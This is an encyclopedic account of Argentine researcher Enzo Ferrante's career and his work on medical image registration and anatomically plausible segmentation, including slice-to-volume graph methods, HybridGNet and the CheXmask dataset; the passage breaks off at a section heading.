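# Enzo Ferrante: career and research in medical imaging and machine learning

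## Education, posts and collaborators

Enzo Ferrante is an Argentine computer scientist who develops machine learning for medical images and studies how it can fail particular groups of patients. He is a staff researcher at CONICET, Argentina's national research council, which places its scientists in institutes. Ferrante trained as a systems engineer in Tandil, earned his doctorate at Université Paris-Saclay and worked in London before returning to Argentina in late 2017. He then led a group at sinc(i), the signals, systems and computational intelligence institute that CONICET shares with the Universidad Nacional del Litoral (UNL) in Santa Fe. According to his most recent biography, he works at LIAA, the applied artificial intelligence laboratory of the University of Buenos Aires.

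### Three tasks, and how a computer learns them

Most of Ferrante's papers are about getting a computer to do one of three tasks. One is *registration*, the alignment of two images so that the same anatomical point has the same position in both. A doctor who compares a brain scan with last year's needs it because the patient never lies in exactly the same position twice and the brain may have changed shape. The computer looks for a transformation that maps one image onto the other. Sometimes a shift and a rotation are enough, but often the image must also stretch or shrink by different amounts in different places, which is called deformable registration. The problem also arises outside medicine. In *When deep learning meets image registration*, an AXA Research Fund profile of one of his projects, Ferrante gives the example of satellite images from before and after a natural disaster. Once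 the images are aligned, the differences between them show the damage.

*Segmentation* means marking the pixels that belong to an organ or a lesion, such as the lungs in a chest X-ray. *Classification* means assessing the whole image, usually by scoring how likely it is to show a given disease.

A programmer can approach any of these tasks by writing rules. In *¿Aprendizaje automágico?*, an introduction to AI for general readers by Ferrante, Alonso Alemany and colleagues, Ferrante compares an ordinary algorithm to a cooking recipe, a fixed sequence of steps. In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples, and the computer works out from them how to do the task. In supervised learning, the examples come with the right answers. To build a lung segmenter, researchers collect X-rays on which experts have traced the lungs, and choose a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers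 (a neural network may have millions). The model marks the lungs on each X-ray, a formula measures how far the result is from the expert's tracing, and the training procedure changes each number slightly to reduce the error. This repeats over many passes through the collection. Unsupervised learning looks for regularities in the data without being given answers.

Researchers then test the model on images that were not used in training, because a model with that many adjustable numbers can score well on its training images just by memorising them. Segmentation is usually scored with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two regions share, divided by the sum of their areas. If the model and the expert each mark 100 pixels and agree on 80 of them, the Dice coefficient is 160/200, or 0.8. Classification is often scored with the AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a random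 diseased case above a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Both scores depend on which patients are in the test set, and a model with a good overall score can still work badly for one group of patients. Ferrante's 2020 study of X-ray classifiers is about that problem.

### Tandil, Paris and London

Ferrante's engineering degree is from UNICEN, the national university in Tandil, in Buenos Aires Province. He did his doctorate in France under Nikos Paragios, a computer vision researcher, at the engineering school CentraleSupélec and at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. In 2014, while still a student, he visited the CVGL laboratory at Stanford University, according to ENST Bretagne's lecturer biography, *Enzo Ferrante*. His thesis, *Graph-based deformable registration* (2016), is largely about finding where a flat image lies inside a three-dimensional scan.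 He and Paragios were still publishing together in 2017 and 2018, according to the publication list in sinc(i)'s *Machine learning for biological and medical image computing*, the web page of Ferrante's later group.

Ferrante then became a postdoctoral researcher at BioMedIA, the biomedical image analysis group at Imperial College London, where he worked with Ben Glocker and Daniel Rueckert. Rueckert and Ferrante appear together on several papers with long author lists in 2017 and 2018, but on none of the later papers that the Santa Fe group selected for its page. His collaboration with Glocker lasted longer. Glocker wrote a 2018 paper with Ferrante and Diego Milone of sinc(i), and in 2020 Glocker worked with two younger members of the Santa Fe group on separate projects, one on correcting implausible organ outlines and the other on reconstructing skulls from which surgeons had removed a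 piece of bone.

Ferrante changed his approach to registration around this time. He told the AXA Research Fund that most research on the subject tried to model the problem explicitly and explain to the computer how to align the images. His own thesis had taken this approach. The fund gave him a postdoctoral fellowship to work on an alternative, in which a convolutional neural network (a type of network that works well on images) learns the alignment from data. He also wanted to build knowledge of anatomy into the network so that it would need fewer training images, an idea that recurs in much of his later work. The fund lists UNL as the host institution, so the fellowship was for work in Argentina.

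### The group in Santa Fe

Ferrante came back at the end of 2017 as an *investigador repatriado* ("repatriated researcher"), according to his biography in *¿Aprendizaje automágico?*. On his return he received a post in CONICET's research career. Most of the full-time posts at sinc(i) come from CONICET, which also sets the rules for promotion, while the university provides teaching posts, most of them part-time, according to the institute's yearly report (sinc(i), 2024). Khipu's *Enzo Ferrante*, a speaker's biography from a Latin American AI meeting, lists his teaching post as a lectureship in digital image processing.

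The CONICET career has five grades, and reaching the top one can take more than 20 years. One computer scientist's curriculum vitae at UNICEN lists *Asistente* in August 2005, *Adjunto* in 2009, *Independiente* in 2012, *Principal* in 2017 and *Superior* in March 2026.

At sinc(i), Ferrante led a group working on machine learning for biological and medical images. He published most steadily with Milone, from 2018 until at least 2025. Rodrigo Echeveste, whose field is computational neuroscience and whose subjects include autism, worked with Ferrante mainly on models that work reliably across different populations and on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether a system works worse for some groups than others.

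Early-career researchers produced much of the work. Agostina Larrazabal and Nicolás Nieto are listed first and second on the 2020 X-ray study, for which Nieto won the Junior Research Parasite Award, a prize for good science using data that others collected. Lucas Mansilla worked on registration with anatomical constraints. Franco Matzkin wrote a thesis with Ferrante at UNL in 2019 and stayed for a doctorate on brain and skull images. Nicolás Gaggion developed networks that extract an organ's shape as a graph, a set of linked points.

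Candelaria Mosquera, a doctoral student under Ferrante according to sinc(i)'s *Candelaria Mosquera*, led a project in the AI programme of the Hospital Italiano de Buenos Aires, which gave the group a link to a working hospital. Agustina Ricci also worked there, and names Echeveste as her adviser and Ferrante as her co-adviser. Echeveste and Ferrante also direct Estanislao Claucich, whose subject in CONICET's directory is detecting bias without labelled data.

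Ferrante kept up his foreign contacts from Santa Fe. According to his website, the Royal Society in London gave him an exchange grant in November 2020 with Alex Frangi and Rodrigo Bonazzola of the University of Leeds for work on imaging genetics, which relates people's genes to what their scans show. Both are among his co-authors on a 2025 paper about reconstructing the heart's shape from MRI. In the summer of 2021 he went to Boston as a Fulbright visiting researcher at the Martinos Center for Biomedical Imaging, at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School. His hosts were Juan Eugenio Iglesias, Adrian Dalca and Bruce Fischl. He and Dalca had already been among the editors of a conference volume in 2018.

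### The move to Buenos Aires

None of Ferrante's biographies gives a date for his move to LIAA, but other documents narrow it down. CONICET Santa Fe's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2023) still listed him at sinc(i) on 30 July 2023. sinc(i)'s *Memoria institucional 2023* (2024) lists him and Milone on the academic committee of a new data science degree, while the next year's report lists Milone but not Ferrante. An undated biography from Diario Crónica, an Argentine newspaper that hosted a page for an AI congress, lists him at LIAA.

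CONICET's files on research fellows are consistent with this. CONICET's *Internal doctoral fellowship* describes a student at the computing institute that houses LIAA who works on models for finding and reducing bias. Ferrante directs the fellowship, and Luciana Ferrer, a co-author of *¿Aprendizaje automágico?*, co-directs it. The student finished a first degree in 2024, so the fellowship probably began no earlier. Ferrante and Federico Ariel also direct a second fellow there, who works on extracting graphs from images. But a fellow's workplace doesn't necessarily show where the supervisor works. CONICET's *Postdoctoral (internal)* describes a fellow who took a doctorate in 2024 and works at sinc(i) under Ferrante and Milone. Ferrante probably moved between the second half of 2023 and the end of 2024, but an absence from a committee list is weak evidence, and he could have moved a little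 later.

His present grade at CONICET is also uncertain. The only grade on record is "Assistant Researcher" (*Asistente*, the lowest grade), listed on sinc(i)'s undated staff page, *Enzo Ferrante*, with a Santa Fe office number. The page dates from his time at sinc(i), so he may have been promoted since. Echeveste is an *Adjunto*, one grade higher, according to his CONICET entry.

Ferrante had already worked with Diego Fernandez Slezak, who directed the new laboratory when *¿Aprendizaje automágico?* came out. They collaborated on a University of Buenos Aires thesis as early as 2018 and on a conference paper that resulted from the partnership in 2019. Ferrante also kept his ties with Santa Fe. He is an author of three of the papers in sinc(i)'s *Memoria Institucional 2025*, all three with Milone and one also with Echeveste.

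### Prizes, teaching and companies

Ferrante won two prizes in 2020. The first, in October, was an award for young researchers from one of Argentina's academies, but his biographies differ on which one. ENST Bretagne and Diario Crónica name the National Academy of Sciences of Argentina, which is in Córdoba. Ferrante's website and the Spanish biography in his book name the National Academy of Exact, Physical and Natural Sciences, a separate body in Buenos Aires. The book also gives the prize's proper name, the *Premio Estímulo*. The Buenos Aires academy is almost certainly the right one, because it fits that title and Ferrante's announcement at the time. The other academy's name looks like a loose translation.

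The second was the Mercosur Science and Technology Award, named after the South American trade bloc. Under the rules issued by MERCOSUR (2020), the prize goes to students, young researchers and research teams, and the theme that year was artificial intelligence. CONICET announced that Brazil's science ministry and its research council, CNPq, made the award on 22 December. Diario Crónica also lists a Google Award for Inclusion Research but gives no year. This may be the international recognition that CONICET Santa Fe reported in July 2023 for a project led by Ferrante on discovering bias in medical image models.

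Outside CONICET, he teaches and works for companies. His entry in The Org, a business directory, lists him as teaching neural networks to data science students at the Universidad de San Andrés and deep learning to management students at the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella. He has also been an invited professor at Paris-Saclay.

Ferrante is connected to Entelai, a start-up that makes machine learning tools for medical imaging, through Fernandez Slezak, who was its chief technology officer as well as the director of LIAA. The Org lists Ferrante as an AI adviser there, while Diario Crónica describes him as a former research scientist. The two descriptions may refer to different periods. At APOLO Biotech he is head of machine learning and works on images of plants. His Santa Fe group had already built ChronoRoot, a system that combines 3D-printed hardware with deep learning to track the growth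 of plant roots.

### Money and staff at sinc(i)

The institute that Ferrante left has since lost most of its national grant income. It received 4.34 million pesos in research grants from the national science agency in 2023 and 0.80 million in 2024. This was a fall of 82% in nominal terms and more in real terms, because prices in Argentina were more than doubling within a year. The agency does not appear in the institute's project income for 2025. One of the agency's grants, which Milone had won with four colleagues, is marked "approved but never funded".

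A foreign grant kept the total up. In 2024 the Human Frontier Science Program, an international funder, paid sinc(i) 34.5 million pesos for a project on viruses in which Milone and Georgina Stegmayer lead the Argentine side. Such grants are tied to a specific subject, and the subject of this one has little to do with medical imaging.

The institute had 16 researchers in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, including two on leave. It gives no reason for the drop, and Ferrante's departure can account for at most one person. In 2024 it wrote of a "crisis" in the science system that most worried doctoral and postdoctoral fellows, because their positions are the least secure, and said that companies in Argentina and abroad were competing for the same young AI specialists. Gaggion, who had represented the fellows on the institute's governing council, defended his thesis in February 2024 and started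 as a postdoctoral scientist at APOLO Biotech in May.

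## Doctoral work on matching a flat image to a three-dimensional scan

Before an operation, doctors have time to take a detailed three-dimensional CT or MRI scan of the patient and mark on it the tumour and whatever the surgeon must avoid. During the operation, the surgeon has much poorer images, such as those from an ultrasound probe, which shows a live but grainy view of one thin slice of the body at a time. If a computer could find the plane of the earlier scan that matches the live slice, the surgeon could see the two side by side, with the doctors' marks in place. But breathing, heartbeat and the surgery itself move and squeeze soft tissue, so the computer must also work out how the slice has changed shape.

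This is slice-to-volume registration, the main subject of Ferrante's work with his supervisor, Paragios, from 2013 to 2017. It is also used in MRI itself, because a scanner often builds a volume slice by slice. If the patient moves between slices, as a fetus does, software has to work out where each slice belongs in the volume. Matching an X-ray to a volume is a different problem, because each pixel of an X-ray adds up everything along a ray through the body, while a pixel in a slice corresponds to a single point.

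### Plane and deformation in one search

Ferrante and Paragios (2015), in *Graph Based Slice-to-Volume Deformable Registration*, wrote the problem as a minimisation:

(T̂, π̂) = argmin over T and π of [ M(I ∘ T, π[J]) + R(T, π) ]

Here *I* is the live slice and *J* is the volume. π is a plane through the volume, and π[*J*] is the flat image made by cutting the volume along that plane. T is a deformation within the plane, and *I* ∘ T is the deformed slice. The matching term M measures how much π[*J*] and *I* ∘ T differ. The regularisation term R penalises unlikely geometry, such as a plane that buckles or tissue that stretches too much. "Argmin" selects the T and π with the lowest total, and the hats mark that choice. Without R the problem would have too many answers, since a sufficiently contorted deformation can make a slice resemble many wrong planes.

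The right M depends on the images. If both come from the same kind of scanner, the program can add up the differences in brightness. This fails when matching ultrasound to MRI, because the same tissue may be bright in one and dark in the other. For these pairs, Ferrante and Paragios used mutual information, which measures how well the brightness in one image predicts the brightness in the other.

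Most earlier methods started from one position and adjusted it continuously as long as the match improved. Such a search can get stuck at a wrong position that matches better than those around it. Ferrante and Paragios instead treated the problem as a choice from finite lists. Paragios had already done this for pairs of images with the same number of dimensions, working with Ben Glocker, who was later Ferrante's colleague in London.

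The program lays a regular grid of control points over the slice and places it in the volume at a starting guess. Each point has a list of possible moves, called labels. The program scores combinations of moves by how well the image around the points would match and how the moves would bend or stretch the grid, then searches for the best combination. The points can move freely in three dimensions, so the resulting grid is only roughly flat. The program fits a plane, π̂, through the grid and projects the points onto it. Their positions on the plane, with smooth interpolation between them, give the deformation T̂. The program then repeats the search with smaller moves and a finer grid. The tests used three grid sizes and four rounds of smaller moves at each size, for a total of 12 searches per slice.

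Trying every combination of labels is infeasible, because a five-by-five grid with 19 labels per point has 19²⁵, or about 10³², combinations. Ferrante and Paragios tried two approximate methods. Loopy belief propagation passes lists of penalties between neighbouring points until the lists settle. The Lazy Flipper changes one label at a time whenever that lowers the total penalty, and tries connected pairs once single changes no longer help. Neither method is guaranteed to find the lowest total penalty on these grids.

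### Three ways to write the labels

Each label in the overparameterised model, from 2013, has five numbers, three for a displacement in space and two for the tilt of the plane at that point. Many planes pass through a single point, so the program needs the tilt to determine which one to cut before it can compare pixels. The model is simple because every term it minimises depends on one point or two neighbours. But each displacement must be listed once for every tilt, so the list of labels grows quickly and still covers the possible combinations sparsely.

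*Slice-to-Volume Deformable Registration* (2015), which Ferrante and Paragios wrote with Vivien Fecamp, introduced the decoupled model. It gives every control point two variables, one for the shift within the plane and another for the plane itself. In the heart test these had 25 and 91 labels, so 116 labels gave 2,275 combinations per point. But the graph is larger, and a five-by-five grid goes from 25 variables and 40 links to 50 variables and 105 links. The model also shares a weakness with its predecessor, because costs on pairs of points keep the grid flat only loosely.

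The same three researchers removed the tilt altogether in *Implicit Planar and In-Plane Deformable Mapping in Medical Images* (2015), which introduced the high-order model. Three points that are not in a line define a plane, so the program can compare images over triangles of control points and needs only a displacement for each point. This reduced the list to 19 labels. However, every cost now depends on three choices, which makes the search harder in principle.

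A rough way to compare the models is to count the entries in the largest table of costs that a single link or triplet can require, using the label counts from the heart test:

| Model | Content of a label | Labels | Largest table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overparameterised | displacement and tilt | 342 | 342² = 116,964 |
| Decoupled | shift within the plane, or choice of plane | 25 and 91 | 91² = 8,281 |
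| High-order | displacement | 19 | 19³ = 6,859 |

So the short list more than makes up for the triplets, which fits the high-order model's good running times in the tests.

The high-order model also uses triplets to keep the grid flat. For three neighbouring points in a row, with new positions p₁, p₂ and p₃ and original spacing d, the bending penalty is ‖p₁ + p₃ − 2p₂‖² / d². Suppose the points are 40 mm apart, the initial spacing in the heart test, and the middle one rises by 5 mm. Along the row the terms cancel (0 + 80 − 2 × 40 = 0). In height they give 0 + 0 − 2 × 5 = −10, so the length is 10 mm and the penalty is 10²/40² = 0.0625. If all three points rise by 5 mm, or the row tilts so that the heights are 0, 5 and 10 mm, the penalty is zero. The grid can therefore move to any plane for free and pays only for bending. (The exponent in the published formula could also cover the denominator,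 but the penalty would then have units and would not add sensibly to the next one.)

A separate penalty limits stretching. It equals (1 − ψ)² + (1 − 1/ψ)², where ψ is the new distance between two neighbours divided by the old one. Doubling or halving a distance gives a penalty of 1.25. In the example, each gap grows from 40 mm to 40.31 mm, which gives a penalty of about 0.0001, so nearly all of the total penalty comes from the bend.

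### Tests on a beating heart and one patient's brain

For the first test, Ferrante and Paragios took a series of MRI volumes of a beating heart and cut slices from it along ten random paths, shifting and tilting the plane a little at each step. Each path gave 19 slices to place in the first volume of the series, for a total of 190. The heart had changed shape between volumes, so the slices were deformed as well as displaced. They used the result for each slice as the starting guess for the next.

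All three models had average errors below 1.5 mm for each direction of shift and below 0.02 radians, or just over one degree, for each rotation. A rotation of 0.02 radians moves a point at the edge of a 150 mm wide slice by another 1.5 mm. To check the deformation, Ferrante and Paragios compared outlines of the inner wall of the heart's left chamber and got a Dice coefficient of around 0.9. The distances between the outlines fell by about two thirds from start to finish. The decoupled model had the smallest and most consistent errors in this test, and it was also the fastest when the search used belief propagation.

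The brain test, which was harder, matched ultrasound slices taken during surgery to an MRI scan taken beforehand. It used 54 cases, in six sequences of nine images, all from one patient in the public MNI BITE collection. The high-order model aligned the ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain) best, with a Dice coefficient about 5% higher, while the decoupled model was again faster. Registration improved the overlap less than it had in the heart. The pair later added a conventional continuous search to the comparison, and it did worse than all three graph models on both sets of images.

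The heart result is good evidence that the search works when the matching term is reliable, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in surgery. The slices came from the same scan series as the volume, so they had none of the noise and missing detail of a live image, and simple differences in brightness were enough to compare them with the volume. The known positions are also less exact than they look. They show where each slice was cut, but a beating heart also moves through the cutting plane, and the models allow deformation only within it.

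The 54 brain images were real, but they all came from one brain, so they were far from independent trials. They can't show whether the high-order model would also do best on other patients, or whether the same settings would suit them. The first slice of each sequence also started near its true position, so the test provides little evidence about recovering from a bad initial guess. Speed was another obstacle, because each of the 12 searches could run for up to 60 seconds and a surgeon moving a probe needs an answer in a fraction of a second.

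### Adding anatomy, and a survey of the field

The methods described so far compare brightness without information about which organ a pixel belongs to. The second part of Ferrante's thesis adds that information in two methods he called "context specific", which also work when both images have the same number of dimensions.

The method starts with a map for each image, already produced by a classifier, that gives the probability that each pixel belongs to a given structure. It then aligns and segments a whole set of images at the same time, using the maps to help align the images and the aligned images to help correct any errors in the maps.

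The other still searches a graph, but it learns the matching term from images on which experts have marked the structures. The best standard measure of similarity for one tissue may be poor for another, so the program learns how to combine several measures for each context. The experts' marks show where the organs are but not how each point moved, so the training method, a latent structured support vector machine, treats the movement as an unknown and estimates it during training.

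Ferrante and Paragios then published *Slice-to-volume medical image registration* (2017), the first comprehensive survey of the subject. Their approach was unusual, since only six of the 87 entries in the survey's comparison of methods use a discrete search, and Ferrante is an author of four of those. Most of the field estimated only a shift and a rotation, partly because, according to the survey, doctors distrusted deformable methods. A deformation can be geometrically right and still make no anatomical sense.

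In their survey, Ferrante and Paragios also noted that the field had no public benchmark designed for the task, and that many groups, including Ferrante's, tested on slices they had cut from volumes themselves. MNI BITE was one of the few public alternatives, but its landmarks are in ultrasound volumes reconstructed from many slices, so they are awkward to use for single slices. Ferrante and Paragios warned that a high Dice coefficient does not guarantee that two outlines agree, and that overlap between large structures is weak evidence of accurate alignment. Both warnings apply to their own results, which is presumably why they also reported distances between outlines.

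They ended by proposing that neural networks might learn the whole task from examples and perform it faster and more accurately than existing methods. Ferrante's research soon turned to neural networks.

### Slice-to-volume registration in 2026

Neural networks have largely replaced earlier methods, at least in research on live guidance. *SCoPE-Reg* (Schwarz, Kleesiek and Rempe, 2026) describes a network that compares an ultrasound slice with a volume. For each small patch of the slice, the network predicts a position in the volume and a weight for the strength of the evidence. A standard formula then gives the rotation and shift that best fit all the positions. This last step resembles Ferrante's fitting of a plane through separately moved points, but the method uses no lists of labels and no repeated search.

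The average error was 0.73 mm on heart ultrasound and 2.27 mm on a prostate set, against 1.24 and 2.63 mm for the best competing method. The worst error on the heart images fell from 12.5 to 5.5 mm. These figures aren't comparable with Ferrante's, which come from different images and a different measure of error. But the network, which handles 51 frames a second, is clearly faster, even allowing for newer hardware.

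Schwarz and colleagues' method aligns images rigidly, without deforming them. They treat this alignment as a starting point for deformable methods, most of which still depend on a good one. Ferrante's models were an attempt to find the plane and the deformation together, but the field has mostly kept these as two steps.

The problem of evidence also remains. *A thorough review on Deep Learning approaches to 2D-to-3D Registration* (Borghesi, van Beurden and colleagues, 2026) covers 41 studies, most of them on X-rays. Only 12 concern slices, and six of those measured accuracy only on simulated data. Three of the six also used real images, but only inspected the results, without a known answer to compare them with.

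Graph search has remained in use on a smaller scale. In 2016 Ferrante and Paragios worked with two researchers at UNICEN, Ferrante's old university, on a simpler version for rigid alignment. *Rigid Slice-To-Volume Medical Image Registration through Markov Random Fields* (Porchetto, Stramana and colleagues, 2016) uses one variable for each of the three rotations and three shifts, and scores the variables in pairs. With 11 values per variable, for example, there are almost 1.8 million joint settings, but the 15 pairs of variables give only 15 × 121 = 1,815 pairs of values to score.

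A French group later built on this to match ultrasound to MRI for surgery on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. In *Recalage et fusion d'images échographiques et par résonance magnétique*, El Bennioui, El Mansouri and colleagues kept the graph search for the plane, refined the result with a continuous search and added a deformation. They reported one case, in which the mutual information between the images rose from 0.46 to 0.56. This is a modest test because the program was designed to increase mutual information.

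Discrete search is also still used to align two volumes. *VoxelOpt* (2025) applies it to abdominal CT scans. It gives every voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) a list of small displacements and uses message passing to make neighbouring choices agree. If each voxel can move by at most one step along each axis, the list has 3³ = 27 labels. That is not many more than the 19 in Ferrante's high-order model, which also has to find the flat image's plane within the volume.

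## Neural networks that produce plausible anatomy

A neural network that segments an organ usually labels each pixel separately, and its training penalises each wrong pixel on its own. It can make mistakes that nobody tracing an organ by hand would make, such as a hole in a lung or a patch of heart near the shoulder. These mistakes barely change the usual scores, which depend on how many pixels are wrong and not on where they are.

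Suppose an organ covers 1,000 pixels and the network misses 120 of them. The Dice coefficient is 2 × 880 / (1,000 + 880), or about 0.94, whether the missing pixels form a thin rim around the edge or a hole in the middle. Mansilla, Milone and Ferrante (2020), in *Learning Deformable Registration of Medical Images with Anatomical Constraints*, made a similar comparison using 20 masks, images that mark the pixels of the lungs and heart. They made four versions of each mask by erasing 120 pixels, trimming the edges in one version and cutting out blocks in the other three. The standard pixel-by-pixel penalty was the same for all four versions.

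The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other, so one stray patch far from the organ makes it large. Much of the evidence for Ferrante's methods rests on this measure, but it is only an indirect measure of plausibility, because a perfectly lung-shaped outline in the wrong place also scores badly.

Since 2017, Ferrante and his colleagues have tried to correct the fault with a shape prior, which is information learned from examples about what an organ normally looks like.

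### A compact code for the shape of a heart

The first version, *Anatomically Constrained Neural Networks (ACNN)* (Oktay, Ferrante and colleagues, 2017), came from Imperial College London. It began with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. This autoencoder reduced a three-dimensional mask of the heart to 64 numbers. These are too few to represent every arrangement of pixels, so training pushes the code to capture how real hearts differ, for example in wall thickness.

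They then trained a second network to segment scans by minimising

L = L_pixel + λ‖f(ŷ) − f(y)‖²

plus a standard term that keeps the network's weights small. Here ŷ is the predicted mask, y is the expert's mask and f is the compressing half of the autoencoder. The first term counts pixel errors and the second compares the two codes, with λ setting its weight. A stray patch may add little to the first term but still change the code. The autoencoder is needed only in training, so the finished network runs as fast as before.

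Oktay and colleagues trained their network on 900 MRI scans of healthy hearts and tested it on 200 more. Adding the shape term without changing the network's size raised the Dice coefficient for the heart muscle from 0.785 to 0.811 and reduced the Hausdorff distance from 9.4 to 7.3 mm. On 30 ultrasound sequences, the Hausdorff distance for the relaxed heart was 7.0 mm, against 11.9 mm for a standard network, while the Dice coefficient was only slightly higher (0.912 against 0.906). One would expect this pattern if the prior mainly removes a few large errors. The team also tried drawing the heart directly from a code, but the Dice coefficient was only 0.734 because the code was too coarse to place the borders.

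Ferrante is the second of the paper's 13 authors. He also co-wrote a 2017 paper, with Sarah Parisot as first author, on predicting disease from a graph of patients. Each node represents a person and holds measurements from their brain scan, and links join people who are alike in other ways, such as sex. A graph neural network combines each person's measurements with those of linked people to predict a diagnosis. Ferrante's Santa Fe group later used the same kind of network on points around an organ.

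### Aligning X-rays of different people

In Santa Fe, Ferrante first applied the shape code to registration. This was the project he had described to the AXA Research Fund, and the 2020 study acknowledges the fund's grant.

The network takes two X-rays and outputs a displacement for every pixel of the first, which a second component applies. As in Ferrante's thesis, the objective has a matching term and a term that discourages unlikely deformations. Mansilla and colleagues added two terms that apply the same deformation to the first X-ray's mask and compare the result with the second X-ray's mask, one pixel by pixel and the other using their autoencoder codes. The graph methods had to repeat their search for each new pair of images, but the network minimises the objective during training and then aligns a new pair in one pass, without masks.

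The test was to align chest X-rays of different people from three public collections: JSRT (Japan, 247 images), Montgomery County (United States, 138) and Shenzhen (China, 662). On JSRT, the network had a Dice coefficient of 0.809 without masks in training, 0.925 with the pixel comparison, 0.934 with the code comparison and 0.943 with both. The corresponding Hausdorff distances were 42, 22, 19 and 18 mm. SimpleElastix, a conventional program that computes the alignment of each pair from scratch, had a Dice coefficient of 0.846 and a Hausdorff distance of 36 mm. The methods ranked in the same order by Dice coefficient on the other two collections.

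Most of the gain came from using masks in training, and the shape code added less. Because the scores measure how well masks line up, they also favour the methods trained on masks. Ferrante had hoped that built-in anatomy would reduce the number of training images needed, but this study did not vary that number.

### Repairing a finished mask

*Post-DAE* (Larrazabal, Martínez, Glocker and Ferrante, 2020) used an autoencoder to repair masks produced by another program. The team damaged expert masks by adding and deleting random shapes, thickening or thinning the organs and scrambling their edges, then trained the autoencoder to recover the originals. Given a faulty mask from any program, it outputs a similar one that looks like the masks in its training set. AXA also funded this work.

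Post-DAE doesn't use the X-ray or scan itself, so it works with any segmentation program and any scanner, but it can't check a repair against the patient's image.

Larrazabal and colleagues compared Post-DAE with a conditional random field, a standard clean-up step that tends to give neighbouring pixels the same label if they look alike. On rough lung masks from an older type of classifier, Post-DAE raised the Dice coefficient from 0.781 to 0.865, while the conditional random field raised it to 0.795. Post-DAE also cut the Hausdorff distance by almost two thirds, compared with 12% for the conditional random field. On the best lung-and-heart masks from the same type of classifier, Post-DAE reduced the Hausdorff distance by 16%, but the Dice coefficient fell slightly, from 0.956 to 0.951. On very poor heart masks, the Dice coefficient rose only from 0.46 to 0.47. The method therefore seems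 most useful for masks that are roughly right but have obvious faults.

### Drawing an organ as linked points

HybridGNet outputs landmarks instead of labelling pixels. These are points on the outlines of the lungs and heart, joined in a fixed graph. Gaggion, Mansilla and colleagues extended a 2021 version of the model in *Improving anatomical plausibility in medical image segmentation via hybrid graph neural networks* (2022). They trained it on JSRT, where each X-ray has 120 landmarks. Experts placed 13 of these at recognisable spots, such as the top of a lung, and the rest are spaced between them. Each landmark therefore marks roughly the same place in every patient.

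The network works in four steps:

1. A convolutional encoder compresses the X-ray into a mean and a spread for each number in a code.
2. The network draws a code from this distribution and rearranges it into a table with a row for each point of a coarse graph.
3. Graph convolutions mix each row with those of nearby points on the outline, and produce a first estimate of the positions.
4. "Skip connections" fetch detail from the encoder's image features around each estimated position, and further graph convolutions, on the full set of points, use this detail to output the final coordinates.

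The fourth step addresses the London group's problem that a short code is too coarse for exact borders. Because the links are fixed, every organ is one closed outline with no stray pieces, although the links alone don't prevent an outline from crossing itself.

Gaggion and colleagues compared HybridGNet with U-Net, the standard network for labelling pixels, and with nnU-Net, a system that configures a U-Net automatically for each dataset and averages five trained copies. These are the average results on the JSRT test images:

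| Method | Lungs, Dice | Lungs, Hausdorff (mm) | Heart, Dice | Heart, Hausdorff (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.981 | 21.8 | 0.942 | 25.2 |
| U-Net with Post-DAE | 0.965 | 18.0 | 0.935 | 15.4 |
| HybridGNet, no skip connections | 0.952 | 15.6 | 0.913 | 13.7 |
| HybridGNet, two skip connections | 0.974 | 12.1 | 0.933 | 11.6 |
| nnU-Net | 0.984 | 9.6 | 0.952 | 9.8 |

U-Net has a better Dice coefficient than HybridGNet but a much worse Hausdorff distance, the fault the group set out to correct. But nnU-Net, which also labels pixels and has no learned shape prior, is better than HybridGNet on both measures. Gaggion and colleagues respond that HybridGNet should be compared with other landmark methods, all of which it beat, because masks don't show which points correspond between patients. HybridGNet is also about five times faster than nnU-Net. Point correspondence and speed are real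 advantages, but they don't make the outlines more accurate. On clear images like those in its training set, a well-tuned pixel network did not need a shape prior.

The prior was more useful when part of the image was missing, which the team tested by covering parts of the X-rays with black boxes. The two pixel networks had slightly higher Dice coefficients for very small boxes, but HybridGNet's results fell more slowly as the boxes grew. The evidence from real obstructions is weaker. On 20 X-rays of patients with pacemakers, HybridGNet beat U-Net but did not differ significantly from nnU-Net. On X-rays from hospitals outside its training set, it was far better than U-Net (a Hausdorff distance of 46 pixels against 128 in Montgomery County) and about level with nnU-Net.

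### Outlining 657,566 X-rays

The three public collections that most studies relied on had fewer than 1,000 expert outlines between them. In *CheXmask*, Gaggion, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) retrained HybridGNet on 911 annotated X-rays and used it to produce 657,566 segmentations of the lungs and heart from five large public collections.

There were too many masks to check by hand, so the team estimated their quality with a method called reverse classification accuracy. It assumes the predicted mask is correct, aligns the X-ray with the five most similar ones that have known outlines, and transfers the mask to each. The estimate is the average Dice coefficient between the transferred masks and the known outlines. The reasoning is that a mask that fits its own X-ray badly should also fit the others badly. To test the method, the team made masks of varying quality by stopping the training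 of 12 U-Nets at different points. The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true Dice coefficients.

Gaggion and colleagues advise users to discard any mask with an estimate below 0.7. Some of the lowest-scoring images were not frontal chest X-rays, and one was an X-ray of a mobile phone. HybridGNet always outputs a full set of landmarks, so it outlined lungs and a heart in that image too.

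Two physicians also checked 250 images, chosen to include difficult ones. Their lung outlines matched HybridGNet's with average Dice coefficients of 0.95 to 0.98, about as closely as the two physicians' outlines matched each other. However, the physicians corrected HybridGNet's landmarks instead of drawing their own, which probably made their outlines more like HybridGNet's. In all five collections, the second physician's heart outlines were closer to HybridGNet's than to the first physician's.

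A single score for each image can't show which part of an outline is unreliable, so Cosarinsky, Gaggion and colleagues (2025), in *CheXmask-U*, added an uncertainty value for every landmark. They drew 50 codes from the encoder's distribution, decoded each one and measured how much each landmark's position varied. Landmarks under an artificial black box varied much more than the others. On expert-corrected images, the correlation between uncertainty and actual error was about 0.6, which makes uncertainty a useful but imperfect guide to error. Under heavy noise, the uncertainty from the version with skip connections fell as the image got worse.

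The uncertainty also separated unsuitable images from normal ones with an AUC of 0.98. But "unsuitable" meant an estimated Dice coefficient below 0.7, so this result mostly shows that two automatic checks agree.

### Training without landmarks

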